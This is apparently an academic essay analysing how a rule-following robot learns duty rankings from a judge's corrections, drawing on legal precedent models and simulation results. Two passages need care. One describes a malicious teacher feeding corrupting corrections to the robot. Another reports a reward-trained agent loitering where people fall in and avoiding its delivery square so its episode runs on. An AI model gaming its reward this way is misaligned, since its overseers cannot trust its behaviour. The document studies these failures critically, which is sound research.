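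Dargasz describes a similar robot that ignores a drowning person and learns the rescue rule when the judge corrects it. If nobody is on the bridge at the time, the chosen scenario is empty and the robot learns the rule without any ranking. So whether it learns to rank rescue above not pushing can depend on whether a pedestrian was there.

The extra ranking has no effect until the two duties conflict. Then, instead of choosing between them at random, the robot always hits the pedestrian to carry out the rescue. That would satisfy a judge who ranks rescue first, but it would appall one who agrees with Ross that the duty not to harm is stricter, and who had only told the robot to help someone within arm's reach.

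The algorithm can also give the robot the reverse of the judge's ranking. Suppose the judge ranks rescue first and the robot has only the rescue rule. This time there are two bridges, with a pedestrian on the nearer one. The robot could reach the swimmer in time over either, so both routes count as a rescue under Baum and colleagues' definition. The robot picks the nearer bridge because that suits its delivery. The judge says the robot should have waited, because someone was on the bridge. The robot then adds the push rule and ranks it above the rescue rule.

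The same judge can thus teach the robot either ranking without having judged any conflict, depending on which rule the robot learned first. In the two-bridge case, the judge's correction at the next real conflict will contradict the robot's ranking, even though the judge has been consistent.

The remedy is to check for a conflict before adding a ranking. The robot already compares the moves that its obligations allow, and it could do so again once it has the new rule. The ranking line would then read

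$$< \;:=\; < \cup\, \{\delta < \delta_{\text{new}} : \delta \in S^* \ \text{and}\ T_1^{\varphi}(s) \cap T_1^{\text{Conc}(\delta)}(s) = \emptyset\},$$

so that the new rule outranks an old one only if no move would have served both. When the swimmer is within reach, pulling them out appears in both sets, and the robot learns the rescue rule alone. With two bridges, setting off for the empty one appears in both sets, and again it adds no ranking.

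To run the check, the robot must know which moves comply with an obligation it may have only just heard of. Baum and colleagues assume it has this knowledge from the start. In Dargasz's experiments, the robot had trained its rescue network before the judge gave any feedback, so it could have run the check there too. A robot that learns of an entirely new duty would have to add the rule first and rank it only after learning how to carry the duty out.

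### Outranking a rule that was not in the way

The check must cover the old rules one at a time, because a real conflict with one of them does not justify outranking the others. For example, the robot might have a third rule to keep the package dry if it contains medicine. The pedestrian is on the bridge, the swimmer is beyond them, and the package contains medicine. The robot can pull the swimmer out from the bridge without getting the package wet, so the medicine rule is compatible with both waiting and rescuing. One proper scenario contains the medicine rule and the waiting rule, and the other contains the medicine rule and the rescue rule.

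If the robot draws the push rule and the medicine rule, the judge tells it that it should have rescued the swimmer. The published update then ranks rescue above both rules. Months later, someone falls in at a spot the robot can reach only by wading, so it wades in and ruins the medicine. That may be the right choice, but perhaps not if a hospital ward is waiting for the package, and nobody had asked the judge whether rescue should come before protecting the medicine. With the pair-by-pair check, the robot would have ranked rescue above only the push rule, because in the first case it could step onto the bridge and keep the package dry.

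Horty's "reason model" of precedent is a close parallel in legal theory. As *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) describes it, a past case consists of its facts, its outcome and the reason for that outcome. The facts are already sorted into factors that favour the plaintiff and factors that favour the defendant. The reason is a set of factors favouring the winner that the judge considers sufficient to outweigh all the factors favouring the loser. If a plaintiff wins on one of two favourable factors, the decision ranks that factor above the defendant's, but not above the plaintiff's other factor.

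Which of the robot's rules conflict depends on the state. Waiting conflicts with the rescue when the swimmer is beyond the pedestrian, but not when the swimmer is within reach, so the robot has to work out in each state which rules opposed the rescue. Baum and colleagues' update drew on work by Ilaria Canavotto and Horty on building norms from individual cases, but the line that ranks the rules does not separate those that opposed the rescue from those that merely applied at the same time.

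Jahn and colleagues go further and give the new rule priority over "every triggered rule in the criticized case", including rules outside the scenario that the agent had chosen. In their example, a patient tells a therapy chatbot that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. A privacy rule protects the patient's location, so the chatbot does nothing, and the judge replies that it should have reported the risk. The chatbot adds a rule for reporting foreseeable harm and ranks it above the privacy rule. These two rules do conflict, because a useful report has to disclose where the patient is.

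But if the patient had also asked for replies in Spanish, that would have triggered the chatbot's rule about following patients' wishes, and the reporting rule would have outranked this rule too. If the patient later wrote "please do not intervene", the chatbot would override that request because of the earlier one about language. In Jahn and colleagues' version, the first message contains no request, so reporting and the wish not to intervene remain unranked, which at least accurately reflects what the judge has taught.

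### What the correction guarantees

Dargasz says that after the update, the agent's reasoning will match the judge's correction in every later situation with the same morally relevant facts. This is true for the push rule and the rescue rule.

The guarantee can fail when there are three rules. Suppose a child, an adult and a dog are drowning in different directions, and the robot has an unranked rule for rescuing each but can go only one way. It picks the dog at random. The judge says it should have rescued the child, so it ranks the child's rule above the dog's. The adult's rule remains unranked because it was not in the chosen scenario. When the same three facts come up again, the robot has an even chance of rescuing the adult and needing another correction.

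If $k$ rules exclude one another and the judge favours one of them, the robot makes $k - 1$ mistakes before it reliably follows that one. Jahn and colleagues' broader update needs only one mistake, because the first correction ranks the favoured rule above all the others that the facts triggered. The broader inference is also sound in this example, because a judge who says that the robot should have gone to the child has ruled out going to the adult as well as going to the dog. Combining the two ideas would work better than using either alone. The combined update would consider every triggered rule, as Jahn and colleagues do, but rank the favoured rule above only those that left no move in common with the obligation the judge named.

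The guarantee also covers only the robot's reasoning. Dargasz's judge expected the robot to stay off occupied bridges, but the robot had learned only to avoid knocking people off, so it stepped onto them and the judge corrected it. The judge also wanted it to rescue whoever had fallen in first, but it went to whoever was closest. In both cases the robot had identified the right obligation but did not fulfil it the way the judge wanted.

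Taken literally, the published update would change the priority order in response to some of these disagreements. If the robot has accepted both rules and the judge dislikes its route to the swimmer, the judge's correction names the rescue. The rescue rule then moves above the push rule, even though the objection had nothing to do with pushing. Dargasz's implementation avoids this by ignoring corrections about obligations the robot had already recognised, but the printed algorithm omits this condition.

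Jahn and colleagues have the agent locate the fault before it changes anything. If its move complied with none of the obligations on its permitted list, the fault lies in execution. If the move did comply with one, the list was wrong and the reason theory needs revising. In their worked example, however, the chatbot attributes the fault to its reasoning because the obligation the judge named was missing from the list. This test gives the right answer there but would fail in an unresolved conflict, where both obligations are on the list. A chatbot that followed the patient's wish and was told it should have reported the risk would find reporting on the list, attribute the fault to execution, and never learn that reporting takes priority.

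Finally, the ranking applies to many more situations than Dargasz's guarantee, which covers only situations with the same facts. The robot uses a fixed priority for every conflict between the two rules. If the judge corrected the robot in a case involving a healthy adult on a low bridge, it will also put rescue first when the pedestrian is a frail old man and the bridge is high. Adding labels for frailty and height would not change this, because the ranking doesn't depend on the other facts of the case the judge corrected.

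## Contradictory corrections and disagreeing judges

Suppose one judge has taught the robot to put the rescue rule first. Another judge later sees the robot knock a pedestrian off the bridge to reach a swimmer. This judge agrees with Ross that the duty not to harm is stricter, and says the robot should have waited because someone was on the bridge. The robot had been following the rescue rule, so the update ranks the push rule above it. The algorithm never deletes a ranking, so the priority order now contains both $\delta_1 < \delta_2$ and $\delta_2 < \delta_1$.

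Baum and colleagues recognised that human feedback could be inconsistent but left the problem to future research. For their first implementation, they planned a program that would give only consistent feedback. However, their definitions are enough to work out by hand what a robot with contradictory rankings would do.

### Two rules that defeat each other

The next time the swimmer is on the far side of the pedestrian, $W = \{B, D, \neg(\text{Wait} \wedge \text{Rescue})\}$. These facts trigger both rules in every scenario the robot tests. The rescue rule excludes waiting, and the push rule excludes rescuing. Since each rule also outranks the other, each defeats the other.

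| Scenario tested | Triggered | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\emptyset$ | $\delta_1, \delta_2$ | none | $\delta_1, \delta_2$ | none, so proper |
| $\{\delta_1\}$ | $\delta_1, \delta_2$ | $\delta_2$ | $\delta_1, \delta_2$ | none |
| $\{\delta_2\}$ | $\delta_1, \delta_2$ | $\delta_1$ | $\delta_1, \delta_2$ | none |
| $\{\delta_1, \delta_2\}$ | $\delta_1, \delta_2$ | $\delta_1, \delta_2$ | $\delta_1, \delta_2$ | none |

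The only proper scenario is the empty one. With no obligations to enforce, the shield allows every move, so the robot continues its delivery by the shortest route. If that route crosses this bridge, the robot walks into the pedestrian, and if it crosses another, the robot leaves the swimmer behind. The robot therefore does worse after two lessons than it did before it was taught any ranking, when it picked one of the two duties and complied with it.

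The fault is easy to miss in testing, because a robot with contradictory rankings would pass every test that didn't force it to choose between the two duties.

Further corrections don't help because they leave the opposite ranking in place. The update ranks the judge's rule above the rules in the chosen scenario, but that scenario is now empty, so the update adds nothing. Jahn and colleagues' broader update, which ranks the new rule above every triggered rule, would only repeat an existing ranking.

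A new rule can get around the problem. Suppose the judge says the robot should have waited because the person on the bridge was frail, and the robot has a label $F$ for frailty. The correction creates a third rule, $\delta_3 = F \to \text{Wait}$, which no other rule outranks. Whenever $F$ holds in such a conflict, $\{\delta_3\}$ is the only proper scenario and the robot waits. If the person isn't frail, the robot still has no duties.

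An engineer can at least find the fault by reading the list of rankings. This is an advantage over systems that learn norms purely through machine learning. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit point out in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* that it is unclear what such systems have learned.

### How easily it happens

A single judge can also give contradictory corrections. Suppose the judge gives the wrong verdict in one conflict out of a hundred, and the robot has already learned the right ranking. The chance that no wrong verdict has overturned the ranking after $n$ conflicts is $0.99^n$, which falls to a half after 69. At the rate Dargasz's robot met conflicts, that would take about 1,600 episodes. A judge who bases verdicts on outcomes may contradict earlier verdicts more often than once in a hundred conflicts.

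Even a judge who makes no mistakes can cause the problem if the robot has already ranked two compatible duties in the wrong order, as in the earlier case with two bridges. A program that gives only consistent feedback is therefore not enough unless the update also checks that two duties conflict before ranking them.

The transitive closure that Dargasz added can turn one mistaken correction into many contradictions. Suppose a judge has taught the robot to rank ten rules from top to bottom, and then mistakenly puts the bottom rule above the top one. Each rule now outranks every other through some chain, so all 45 pairs become contradictory. Without the closure, the mistake would make at most one pair contradictory.

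The obvious fix is to let the newest correction override the older one, by deleting the opposite ranking before adding the new one. A judge's mistake would then last only until the judge next corrected it. But if two judges disagree, the robot will follow whichever spoke last. The closure can also restore a deleted ranking if a chain of other rankings implies it. Keeping the oldest correction instead is more stable, but it makes the first judge's mistakes permanent.

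### What a precedent settles

Courts face the same choice between stability and correction. In the common law, they decide disputes one at a time, and earlier decisions, or precedents, constrain later ones. Horty, in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, argues that courts are best thought of as generating a social priority ordering on reasons, piece by piece. Ilaria Canavotto and Horty applied this idea to machines in *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, the 2022 paper that inspired the robot's update. In a later talk with the same title, Canavotto (2023) discussed a robot childminder as one possible application, which is a good test case because two parents can easily give conflicting rulings.

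In Horty's *reason model*, a precedent is a triple $c = \langle X, R, s \rangle$, made up of its facts, the court's reason and the winning side. Write $X^{\bar{s}}$ for the facts in $X$ that favour the loser. If $U$ is a reason for the losing side and $V$ a reason for the winning side, the precedent ranks $V$ above $U$ under this condition:

$$U <_c V \quad \text{if and only if} \quad U \subseteq X^{\bar{s}} \ \text{and}\ R \subseteq V.$$

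So the court's reason, and any stronger reason that contains it, outranks any reason the losing side could have cited from the facts of that case. A *case base* is a collection of precedents. It is inconsistent if it ranks one reason both above and below another. If the case base is consistent, a court may make a new ruling only if adding it keeps the case base consistent.

Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, gives the example of a passenger who wanted to take a pet crocodile on a flight. The crocodile was restrained by a leash or cage, which favoured the passenger, but it posed a safety or hygiene risk, which favoured the airline. The court found for the airline because of the risk. In a new case, an airline refuses to carry a dog that is also restrained and also poses a risk, but is the passenger's assistance animal.

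The court cannot use the dog's leash as its reason to find for this passenger, because the crocodile case ranked that reason below the risk. It can still find for the passenger because the dog is an assistance animal, a reason that was absent from the crocodile case. Lawyers call this *distinguishing* the earlier case. The passenger would win under either ruling, so the precedent limits the court's reasons but leaves the outcome open.

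A precedent sometimes fixes the outcome of a later case. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) describes a plaintiff who won a trade-secrets case because the defendant had obtained the secret by deception, even though the information was available elsewhere and the plaintiff had disclosed it to outsiders. If another defendant uses deception and its only defence is that the information was available elsewhere, the plaintiff must win again. But if the defendant bribed an employee and the product could be reverse-engineered, the court may decide either way, because no earlier court has weighed those two facts against each other.

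In the bridge case, this model would have prevented the second judge from overturning the first. The first correction ranked $\{D\}$ above $\{B\}$. "You should have waited, because someone was on the bridge" would reverse that ranking, and someone was on the bridge the first time too. The second judge could still say that the robot should have waited because the pedestrian was frail, if the pedestrian was frail this time and not the first time. The published update would handle this correctly by adding the rule $F \to \text{Wait}$ and ranking it above the rescue rule. The robot would then wait for frail pedestrians and still go ahead with the rescue when the pedestrian was sturdy.

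Before accepting a correction, the robot could check it against past cases. If it found a contradiction, it would show the judge the earlier case and ask what was different. This would catch most corrections given by mistake. It would help less with real disagreement, because a judge who thinks the first ranking was wrong has to accept it or look for a difference between the cases. There nearly always is one if the robot has enough labels, but if it has too few, a judge may see an important difference and have no way to tell the robot about it.

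A judge can also reinterpret the earlier case. Suppose the first judge's only stated reason was that the swimmer was drowning, but the bridge also happened to be low. When the same conflict comes up on a high bridge, another judge might say that the first ruling depended on the bridge being low. Mullins calls this *restrictive reinterpretation*. If courts could do it without limit, the reasons given in earlier judgments would no longer constrain later judges. A precedent would bind only where the new case was at least as strong for the side that won the earlier one, with all the facts that had favoured that side and no new facts against it. Mullins suggests treating reinterpretation as a constrained way of overruling a precedent, so that it needs more justification than distinguishing.

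Under the published update, the robot keeps the ranking but discards the case it came from, so nobody can reinterpret the correction later. A year on, the robot's reason theory would not show that the bridge had been low. Storing the labels with each correction would take very little memory.

### When the precedents already clash

Real case bases contain contradictions. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) includes an example in which one precedent requires a decision for the plaintiff in a new case and another requires a decision for the defendant. If a court may only make rulings that leave the case base consistent, it can't make any ruling here, because adding a ruling never removes an old contradiction. A robot with contradictory rankings has the opposite problem, because it may do anything.

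Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, studies a milder test that Horty had suggested. A court may make any ruling that adds no *new* contradictions. With $\text{inc}(\Gamma)$ for the set of contradictory pairs in a case base $\Gamma$, the court may add the case $c$ if

$$\text{inc}(\Gamma \cup \{c\}) \subseteq \text{inc}(\Gamma).$$

If one judge has ruled "rescue, because someone was drowning" and another has ruled "wait, because someone was on the bridge" on the same facts, a third judge may give either ruling, because either one only repeats a contradiction already on record. The robot would again have to choose between two duties, which is reasonable when the only two judges to have considered the question disagree.

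Conflicting precedents can still constrain later rulings. Canavotto's main example can be adapted to the bridge scenario. In the first case, a child was drowning and an ordinary pedestrian was on the bridge, and the judge said to go because someone was drowning. In the second, an adult was drowning and the pedestrian was frail, and the judge said to wait because someone was on the bridge. In the new case, which the judge has yet to decide, a child is drowning and the pedestrian is frail.

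A third judge may decide either way but has to cite the special fact that supports the decision. The judge may say "wait, because someone frail is on the bridge" or "go, because a child is drowning". "Go, because someone is drowning" is not allowed. Neither is "wait, because someone is on the bridge", since that would rank the mere presence of a pedestrian above a drowning child. The first case established the opposite ranking, and no one has contradicted it.

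Canavotto proves that some ruling is always permitted, however badly the precedents conflict, and that a court is never required to decide both ways. Canavotto also shows that the test can be done with $p + 2q$ comparisons, where $q$ is the number of past cases decided for the side the court now favours and $p$ is the number decided against it. With fifty of each, that is 150 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair of opposing reasons built from twenty facts would take about a million.

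In a simple version, the robot would ignore any ranking that holds in both directions when it works out which rules defeat which. The two duties at the bridge would then count as unranked, and the robot would choose between them at random. It would keep choosing at random however often one judge repeated the same correction, so somebody would still have to settle the disagreement.

### Three judges and a vote

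Suppose a panel settles disagreements by majority vote. The robot has the push rule, the rescue rule and the rule about keeping medicine dry, and the three judges rank them as follows:

| Judge | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rescue | Push | Medicine |
| B | Push | Medicine | Rescue |
| C | Medicine | Rescue | Push |

Each ranking is defensible. A gives priority to people in danger and ranks the cargo last. B thinks the robot must first avoid doing harm, then honour its commitment to the hospital, and only then help strangers. C puts the patients on the ward who need the medicine first, then the swimmer, who will die without help, and last the pedestrian, whom the robot can probably pull out.

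The panel votes on each pair as conflicts arise. A and C outvote B to put rescue above not pushing. A and B outvote C to put not pushing above the medicine. B and C outvote A to put the medicine above rescue. The majority's ranking is circular, although each judge's own ranking is consistent and nobody has made a mistake. The Marquis de Condorcet described this voting paradox in the eighteenth century.

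Under the 2024 update, the robot follows the majority in conflicts between any two of the rules. If all three exclude one another, each rule defeats another and the only proper scenario is again empty, so the robot has no duties. Under Dargasz's version, the closure makes every rule outrank every other, so after the third vote the robot fails in two-rule conflicts as well.

The legal test would not detect this. In the reason model, every fact favours one of two sides, so the model can't represent three duties that all oppose one another. The test also detects only pairs of reasons that have been ranked both ways, and none of these votes reverses another. The robot would have to check whether a new ranking contradicts the earlier ones taken together.

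If it did that and refused the third ranking, the result would depend on the order of the votes, even though the panel voted honestly every time. That order is set by the order in which accidents happen on the river. If the first two votes are rescue against pushing and pushing against medicine, the robot ends up with A's ranking. If they are pushing against medicine and medicine against rescue, it ends up with B's, and the remaining combination gives it C's. Computing the closure and then ignoring every ranking that holds both ways is fairer, but it leaves all three rules unranked and the robot choosing at random.

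If three judges each picked one of the six possible rankings at random, the chance of a circle would be 1 in 18. Circles are more likely with more rules and less likely when judges share many values. Even if the judges don't agree completely, no circle can arise with three rules and an odd number of judges if there is a rule that nobody puts last. For example, if B came to accept that rescue matters more than medicine, but still put not pushing first, the majority would settle on A's ranking.

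### Who gets to be the judge

Dargasz describes the judge as a designated moral authority, for example a group of the system's stakeholders. An earlier system, GenEth, relied on domain experts instead. According to Alcaraz and colleagues, these experts first decided which features of a situation were ethically relevant, then determined the correct action in a set of dilemmas.

Ethicists are used to spotting relevant differences between cases and noticing when two of their own verdicts clash, which are the skills needed for the reason model. But they disagree about theory, so whoever appoints the ethicist has much influence over the ranking. It is also not obvious that being good at moral argument entitles anyone to decide what risks other people run when they cross a bridge.

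Stakeholders have a better claim to that because they bear the risks, but they also have their own interests. The delivery company would like fewer interruptions, the hospital wants its medicine, and people who cross the bridge every day may care more about the push rule than people who swim. A panel of stakeholders therefore has to include people who are never the robot's customers, though visitors who fall into the water will still have had no say.

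Public deliberation could give the ranking wider legitimacy, and discussion might bring judges close enough together to avoid a voting circle. It is too slow to correct individual moves, but it could settle the main priorities in advance and leave unforeseen cases to a smaller panel. Courts offer a model for this division of labour. Broughton's *Vertical precedents in formal models of precedential constraint* develops a model in which the force of a precedent depends on how the court that set it ranks relative to the court now deciding. A robot could likewise let a public body's ruling override an operator's, and use the newest ruling only to settle contradictions at the same level. The published form of correction contains an obligation and a fact, so it would also need to record who gave it.

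Baum and colleagues call an action *justified* if the reasons the agent has favour it, and *justifiable* if the reasons that actually hold favour it. This distinction lets them avoid the relativist conclusion that, if one town teaches its robot to put rescue first and another teaches the opposite, each robot is right by local standards. A judge can change the reasons a robot has without changing which reasons are good, so a badly taught robot may act on its reasons and still do wrong.

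That answers the charge in principle. Olson's *A Formal Theory of Norms* similarly defines morality as a set of objective norms that can be used to criticise a society's own. The towns can disagree even if there is a right answer, just as doctors can disagree even if there is a right diagnosis. But doctors can often find out later who was right, and it is much less clear how the towns could. Some variation is harmless, such as which side of the bridge the robot should keep to, but it is harder to treat whether the robot lets a swimmer drown as a local custom.

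### Teachers who mean harm

A malicious teacher can do damage even without a moral conflict. Suppose someone is drowning beyond an empty bridge and the robot sets off to help. The teacher tells it that it should have waited because someone was drowning. The 2024 update doesn't check whether that fact is a sensible ground for the obligation, so the robot adds the rule $D \to \text{Wait}$ and ranks it above the rescue rule. From then on, it stays off the bridge whenever someone is drowning on the other side.

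Researchers have tried to guard against such teaching in a different kind of norm learner, one that learns norms from what people tell it, by giving it fixed moral axioms. They added prohibitions that no testimony can overturn, along with rules for inferring further norms from them. They then trained the system on hostile testimony and tested whether it could reach moral conclusions when others told it the opposite, using a task adapted from research on moral development. The system still evaluated moral situations correctly and could still learn ordinary conventions from its teachers.

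The robot could use axioms in the same way. If the designers made it an axiom that danger to a person's life is never a reason to withhold help, the robot would reject the teacher's correction without changing the priority order. The designers would be settling a moral question in advance, which learning from a judge was meant to avoid, but few people would dispute their answer.

Axioms are less useful for the conflict at the bridge. The push rule and the rescue rule both protect people, so a teacher who reverses their order breaks no axiom that most people would accept. A teacher who gives both corrections, one after the other, breaks no such axiom either, but leaves the robot with no duties whenever the two rules conflict. The robot can guard against this only by handling contradictions better and being more careful about whose corrections it accepts.

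## What happened when the method was tested in simulation

Dargasz tested the method with a judge program that ranked the rescue rule above the push rule, never contradicted itself and checked every move. A robot should learn a ranking easily under these conditions, so the more interesting results are about how it used the ranking.

### One bridge and two walkers

The main map is a grid of 7 by 7 squares, with land at the top and bottom and three rows of water in between. A bridge one square wide runs down the middle. One person walks across the bridge. Another walks along the southern shore to a dangerous spot at the eastern end and always falls in. If the robot bumps into the person on the bridge, that person always falls in. Anyone in the water drowns after 15 steps, but the robot can't see how long a swimmer has left.

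Before the judge gave any feedback, Dargasz trained three neural networks separately. The delivery network trained for 3,000 episodes and was rewarded for reaching the delivery square. The rescue network trained for the same number of episodes and was rewarded once nobody was left in the water. The bridge-guarding network trained on 30,000 random positions. The shield blocked every move whose estimated risk of knocking someone off the bridge was above 0.8.

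On this map the shield blocked exactly the moves that would have taken the robot onto an occupied bridge square. Most of the estimates for those moves were close to 1, but three of about fifty were between 0.81 and 0.85. With a threshold of 0.85, the robot could have pushed someone in those three positions even though the push rule was binding in its reasoning.

The judge then gave corrections for 100 episodes, and the robot learned both rules and their ranking. Dargasz checked this in three staged situations, using a diagram of the facts the robot had recognised and the obligations it had derived. When a person was ahead of it on the bridge, the robot paused for a step and then continued. When a person was in the water, it went to pull them out. When the two duties conflicted, it went to rescue the person in the water.

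Each of these skills took thousands of rounds of practice to learn, whereas a ranking can be learned from a single correction. Most of the failures in the experiments were failures in the skills.

### Forty-four pushes

Across 1,000 test episodes, the robot delivered its package every time. Somebody ended up in the water in 631 episodes, and the robot got everyone out in all of them. It pushed someone off the bridge in the 44 episodes where it detected a moral conflict and in no others, so its behaviour matched the ranking exactly.

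The pushes probably saved nobody. Going by the map's coordinates, the robot is never more than eleven moves from the square where it can reach the swimmer, so an unobstructed rescue takes at most twelve of the fifteen steps. Dargasz confirms that the robot could have waited a step for the pedestrian to move on and still arrived in time. Pushing didn't gain that step, because the pedestrian was then the nearest person in the water and the robot spent at least one step pulling them out first.

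A robot with the opposite ranking might therefore have rescued everyone without pushing anyone. It would have held back at the bridge until the pedestrian moved and the conflict ended, then followed the rescue rule again. It might have lost a step or two by turning towards its delivery in the meantime. Dargasz wrote judges with several rankings but used only the one that put rescue first, so the simulation did not test this robot.

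The ranking isn't necessarily bad, because the judge was supposed not to know how long swimmers could stay afloat, and the robot did lose some swimmers in versions of the map with random drowning. But on the main map, the ranking led to 44 pushes and had no visible benefit to offset them.

### An agent that learned from reward

For comparison, Dargasz trained an agent by a method that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues had developed. This reward-trained agent has no rules and no judge. At each step it receives

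$$r = r_{\text{deliver}} + w\,(r_{\text{push}} + r_{\text{rescue}}),$$

where a delivery earns 1, a push costs 1, and emptying the water earns 1. The method looks for the smallest weight $w$ at which every policy that earns the most total reward also earns the most moral reward.

The weight needed depends on the hardest case, in which the agent is about to deliver and has to turn back for a swimmer. The discount factor in these experiments was 0.9, so a reward twelve steps away is discounted to about $0.9^{12} \approx 0.28$ of its value. It must therefore be about three and a half times as large to match an immediate delivery worth 1. A weight of 0.53 was enough when the agent always started from the same corner, but covering all positions required at least 3.56.

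However, Dargasz gives the weight used in training as 3.45, both in the text and in a figure caption. One of the two numbers may be a misprint. If both are right, the agent trained with a weight below the minimum, and the method's guarantee fails for at least the position that determined that minimum. The minimum is an estimate, because the map has too many positions to list and Dargasz sampled them instead.

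After 30,000 episodes of training, the agent made its delivery in all 1,000 test episodes and pushed nobody. Somebody fell into the water in 874 of those episodes, and the agent got everyone out each time.

Both agents rescued everyone who fell in, so Dargasz's statement that the judge-taught robot "performed significantly fewer rescues" is true but misleading. It made fewer rescues because fewer people fell in during its episodes. An episode ends with the delivery, and this robot often delivered before the walker on the shore had reached the dangerous spot. The reward-trained agent delayed its delivery, went to the spot and waited for the walker to fall in, which Dargasz regards as overfitting to this one map.

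If the simulation had continued after the delivery, the walker would still have fallen in, and nobody knows whether the judge-taught robot would have got there in time. Waiting at the spot doesn't make the reward-trained agent more caring. It had no way to warn the walker and no incentive to, because it earned nothing if the walker stayed dry.

The difference in pushes is real. Dargasz attributes this to the reward-trained agent having learned from experience that it could wait a step and still have enough time for the rescue. By waiting, it lost at most a tenth of the rescue reward, whereas a push subtracted a full point before weighting.

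But these rewards favour waiting even when there is no time. Suppose the swimmer will drown unless the agent pushes past the pedestrian, and the rescue would then take eight more steps. The push carries an immediate penalty of $w$, while the discounted reward for the rescue is only $0.9^8 w \approx 0.43w$, so the agent earns more by letting the swimmer drown. The same holds if five people are drowning, because the reward for emptying the water doesn't depend on how many people were in it.

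The reward-trained agent therefore also had a ranking, the reverse of the judge's. This ranking followed from a penalty and a reward of equal size, with the penalty coming first, rather than from anyone's choice. Waiting did no harm on this map, so the agent with this ranking was bound to look better. A map with less time to spare could have reversed the result.

The two agents differed less in how they handled the package. On another map, somebody was stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning, and a slightly longer route to them led past the delivery square. Both agents took the direct route and left the delivery for later. Dargasz doubts that this is always right, since the robot's owners bought it to deliver packages and a short delay would do the person little harm. When Dargasz placed the reward-trained agent right beside the delivery square, the agent walked around the square,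 because delivering the package would have ended the episode before the rescue.

### Moving the danger

Dargasz trained both agents on a map with two bridges and a dangerous spot on the southern shore, then moved the spot onto one of the bridges to test how well they handled the change. Each row covers 1,000 episodes, and all the agents made their delivery in every episode.

| Stage | Agent | Episodes with someone in the water | Times it emptied the water | Pushes |
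|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original map | Judge-taught | 537 | 536 | 17 |
| Original map | Reward-trained | 877 | 877 | 0 |
| Spot moved | Judge-taught | 396 | 99 | 0 |
| Spot moved | Reward-trained | 791 | 61 | 7 |
| After retraining | Judge-taught | 396 | 417 | 0 |
| After retraining | Reward-trained | 817 | 817 | 0 |

(The 417 is larger than the 396 because the robot can empty the water more than once in an episode.)

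Both agents failed badly when the spot where people fall in moved. The judge-taught robot recognised its duty to rescue but headed for the old spot. Dargasz fixed this by training a new rescue network for 7,000 episodes and changing nothing else. The reward-trained agent needed a new weight, 2.2 instead of 1.95, and another 30,000 episodes of training. Being able to replace one part is a practical advantage, although nobody measured the minimum retraining either agent needed. Dargasz also grants that training on more varied maps could have prepared the networks for a change like this.

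Tests on another pair of maps showed that the parts are not fully independent. These maps have two bridges, one of them blocked by a person who never moves. The delivery network first trained without the shield and learned the shortest route, which led over the blocked bridge. In the tests the shield stopped the robot from entering, so it kept trying and delivered nothing in 1,000 episodes. When the delivery network trained with the shield switched on, the robot learned to take the other bridge and delivered every time. Emery Neufeld and colleagues had run into the same problem with their normative supervisor.

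A robot that learns a new prohibition from the judge after it has started work may therefore have to relearn its job. A new duty to rescue is easier to add, because the rescue network takes over when somebody needs help.

Dargasz then moved the person to the other bridge:

| Stage | Deliveries | Pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Judge-taught, no retraining | 1,000 | 438 |
| Judge-taught, new bridge-guarding network | 586 | 0 |
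| Judge-taught, new bridge-guarding and delivery networks | 1,000 | 0 |
| Reward-trained, no retraining | 477 | 195 |
| Reward-trained, new weight and full retraining | 1,000 | 0 |

These 438 pushes broke the push rule without a rescue to justify them. The robot detected no conflicts in these episodes, and nothing was wrong with its rules, which prohibited pushing the person on the bridge. But the bridge-guarding network had not been trained on examples of a person on that bridge, and it allowed the move. The diagram of the robot's reasons alone would not have revealed the error.

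The judge couldn't have helped either, because the judge would have cited the push rule, which the robot already accepted, and Dargasz's implementation ignores corrections that cite a rule the robot already accepts. The reward-trained agent pushed fewer than half as many people, but it failed to deliver in more than half the episodes.

### A larger map

The largest test used a 9-by-9 grid with three bridges and four people walking around. Swimmers lasted 20 steps here. Dargasz trained the delivery and rescue networks for 5,000 episodes each and the bridge-guarding network on 100,000 positions. The judge again gave corrections for 100 episodes.

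The robot completed its delivery in all 1,000 test episodes. At least one person ended up in the water in 577 episodes, and the robot got everyone out 568 times. It therefore failed to do so in at least nine episodes, and perhaps a few more if it cleared the water twice in others. It faced 40 conflicts and pushed 40 people. Altogether, 602 people went into the water, but Dargasz doesn't report how many drowned.

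There is no reward-trained agent to compare it with, because the search for the weight $w$ exceeded the two-hour limit. Dargasz concludes that the method of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues does not scale even to moderately larger maps. This is a fair criticism of their way of finding $w$, which requires working out the returns of many possible policies, but it doesn't apply to reward in general. A designer could pick a weight by hand and train an agent on the larger map, though without the guarantee.

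The judge-taught robot's task also grew only modestly. It had more bridges and people to deal with, but still only two rules and one pair to rank. The argument for teaching rankings through corrections is based on agents with dozens of rules, but no experiment has yet used more than two.

### Agreeing on the ranking but not on the act

During the 100 episodes of feedback, the judge kept objecting even after the robot had learned, as intended, which duty came first, because they still differed on what counted as carrying out that duty.

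A component of the judge program translates each obligation into moves. Under its translations, the robot had to keep off occupied bridges and rescue whoever had fallen in first. But the robot had learned its skills from rewards that Dargasz wrote by hand, which were not connected to the judge. It lost reward only for pushing someone, so it walked right up to people on the bridge. It also went to the nearest swimmer first, because it was rewarded for clearing people from the water.

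Either going to the nearest swimmer first or following the judge's rule can be the right choice. Suppose one swimmer is five steps away and can last five more steps, while another has just fallen in beside the robot. If the robot goes to the nearest first, the further swimmer drowns, whereas the judge's rule sends it to the further swimmer first and saves both. But if the further swimmer is already too far away to reach in time, the judge's rule sends the robot on a useless trip while the nearer one may drown. The robot couldn't tell these cases apart because it couldn't see how long each swimmer had left.

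A correction can't settle such a disagreement, because it leaves out how to fulfil the obligation. Dargasz suggests teaching the robot a more specific duty, such as rescuing a particular person first. The judge could then name that duty in a correction, but the robot would need to learn a new skill to fulfil it.

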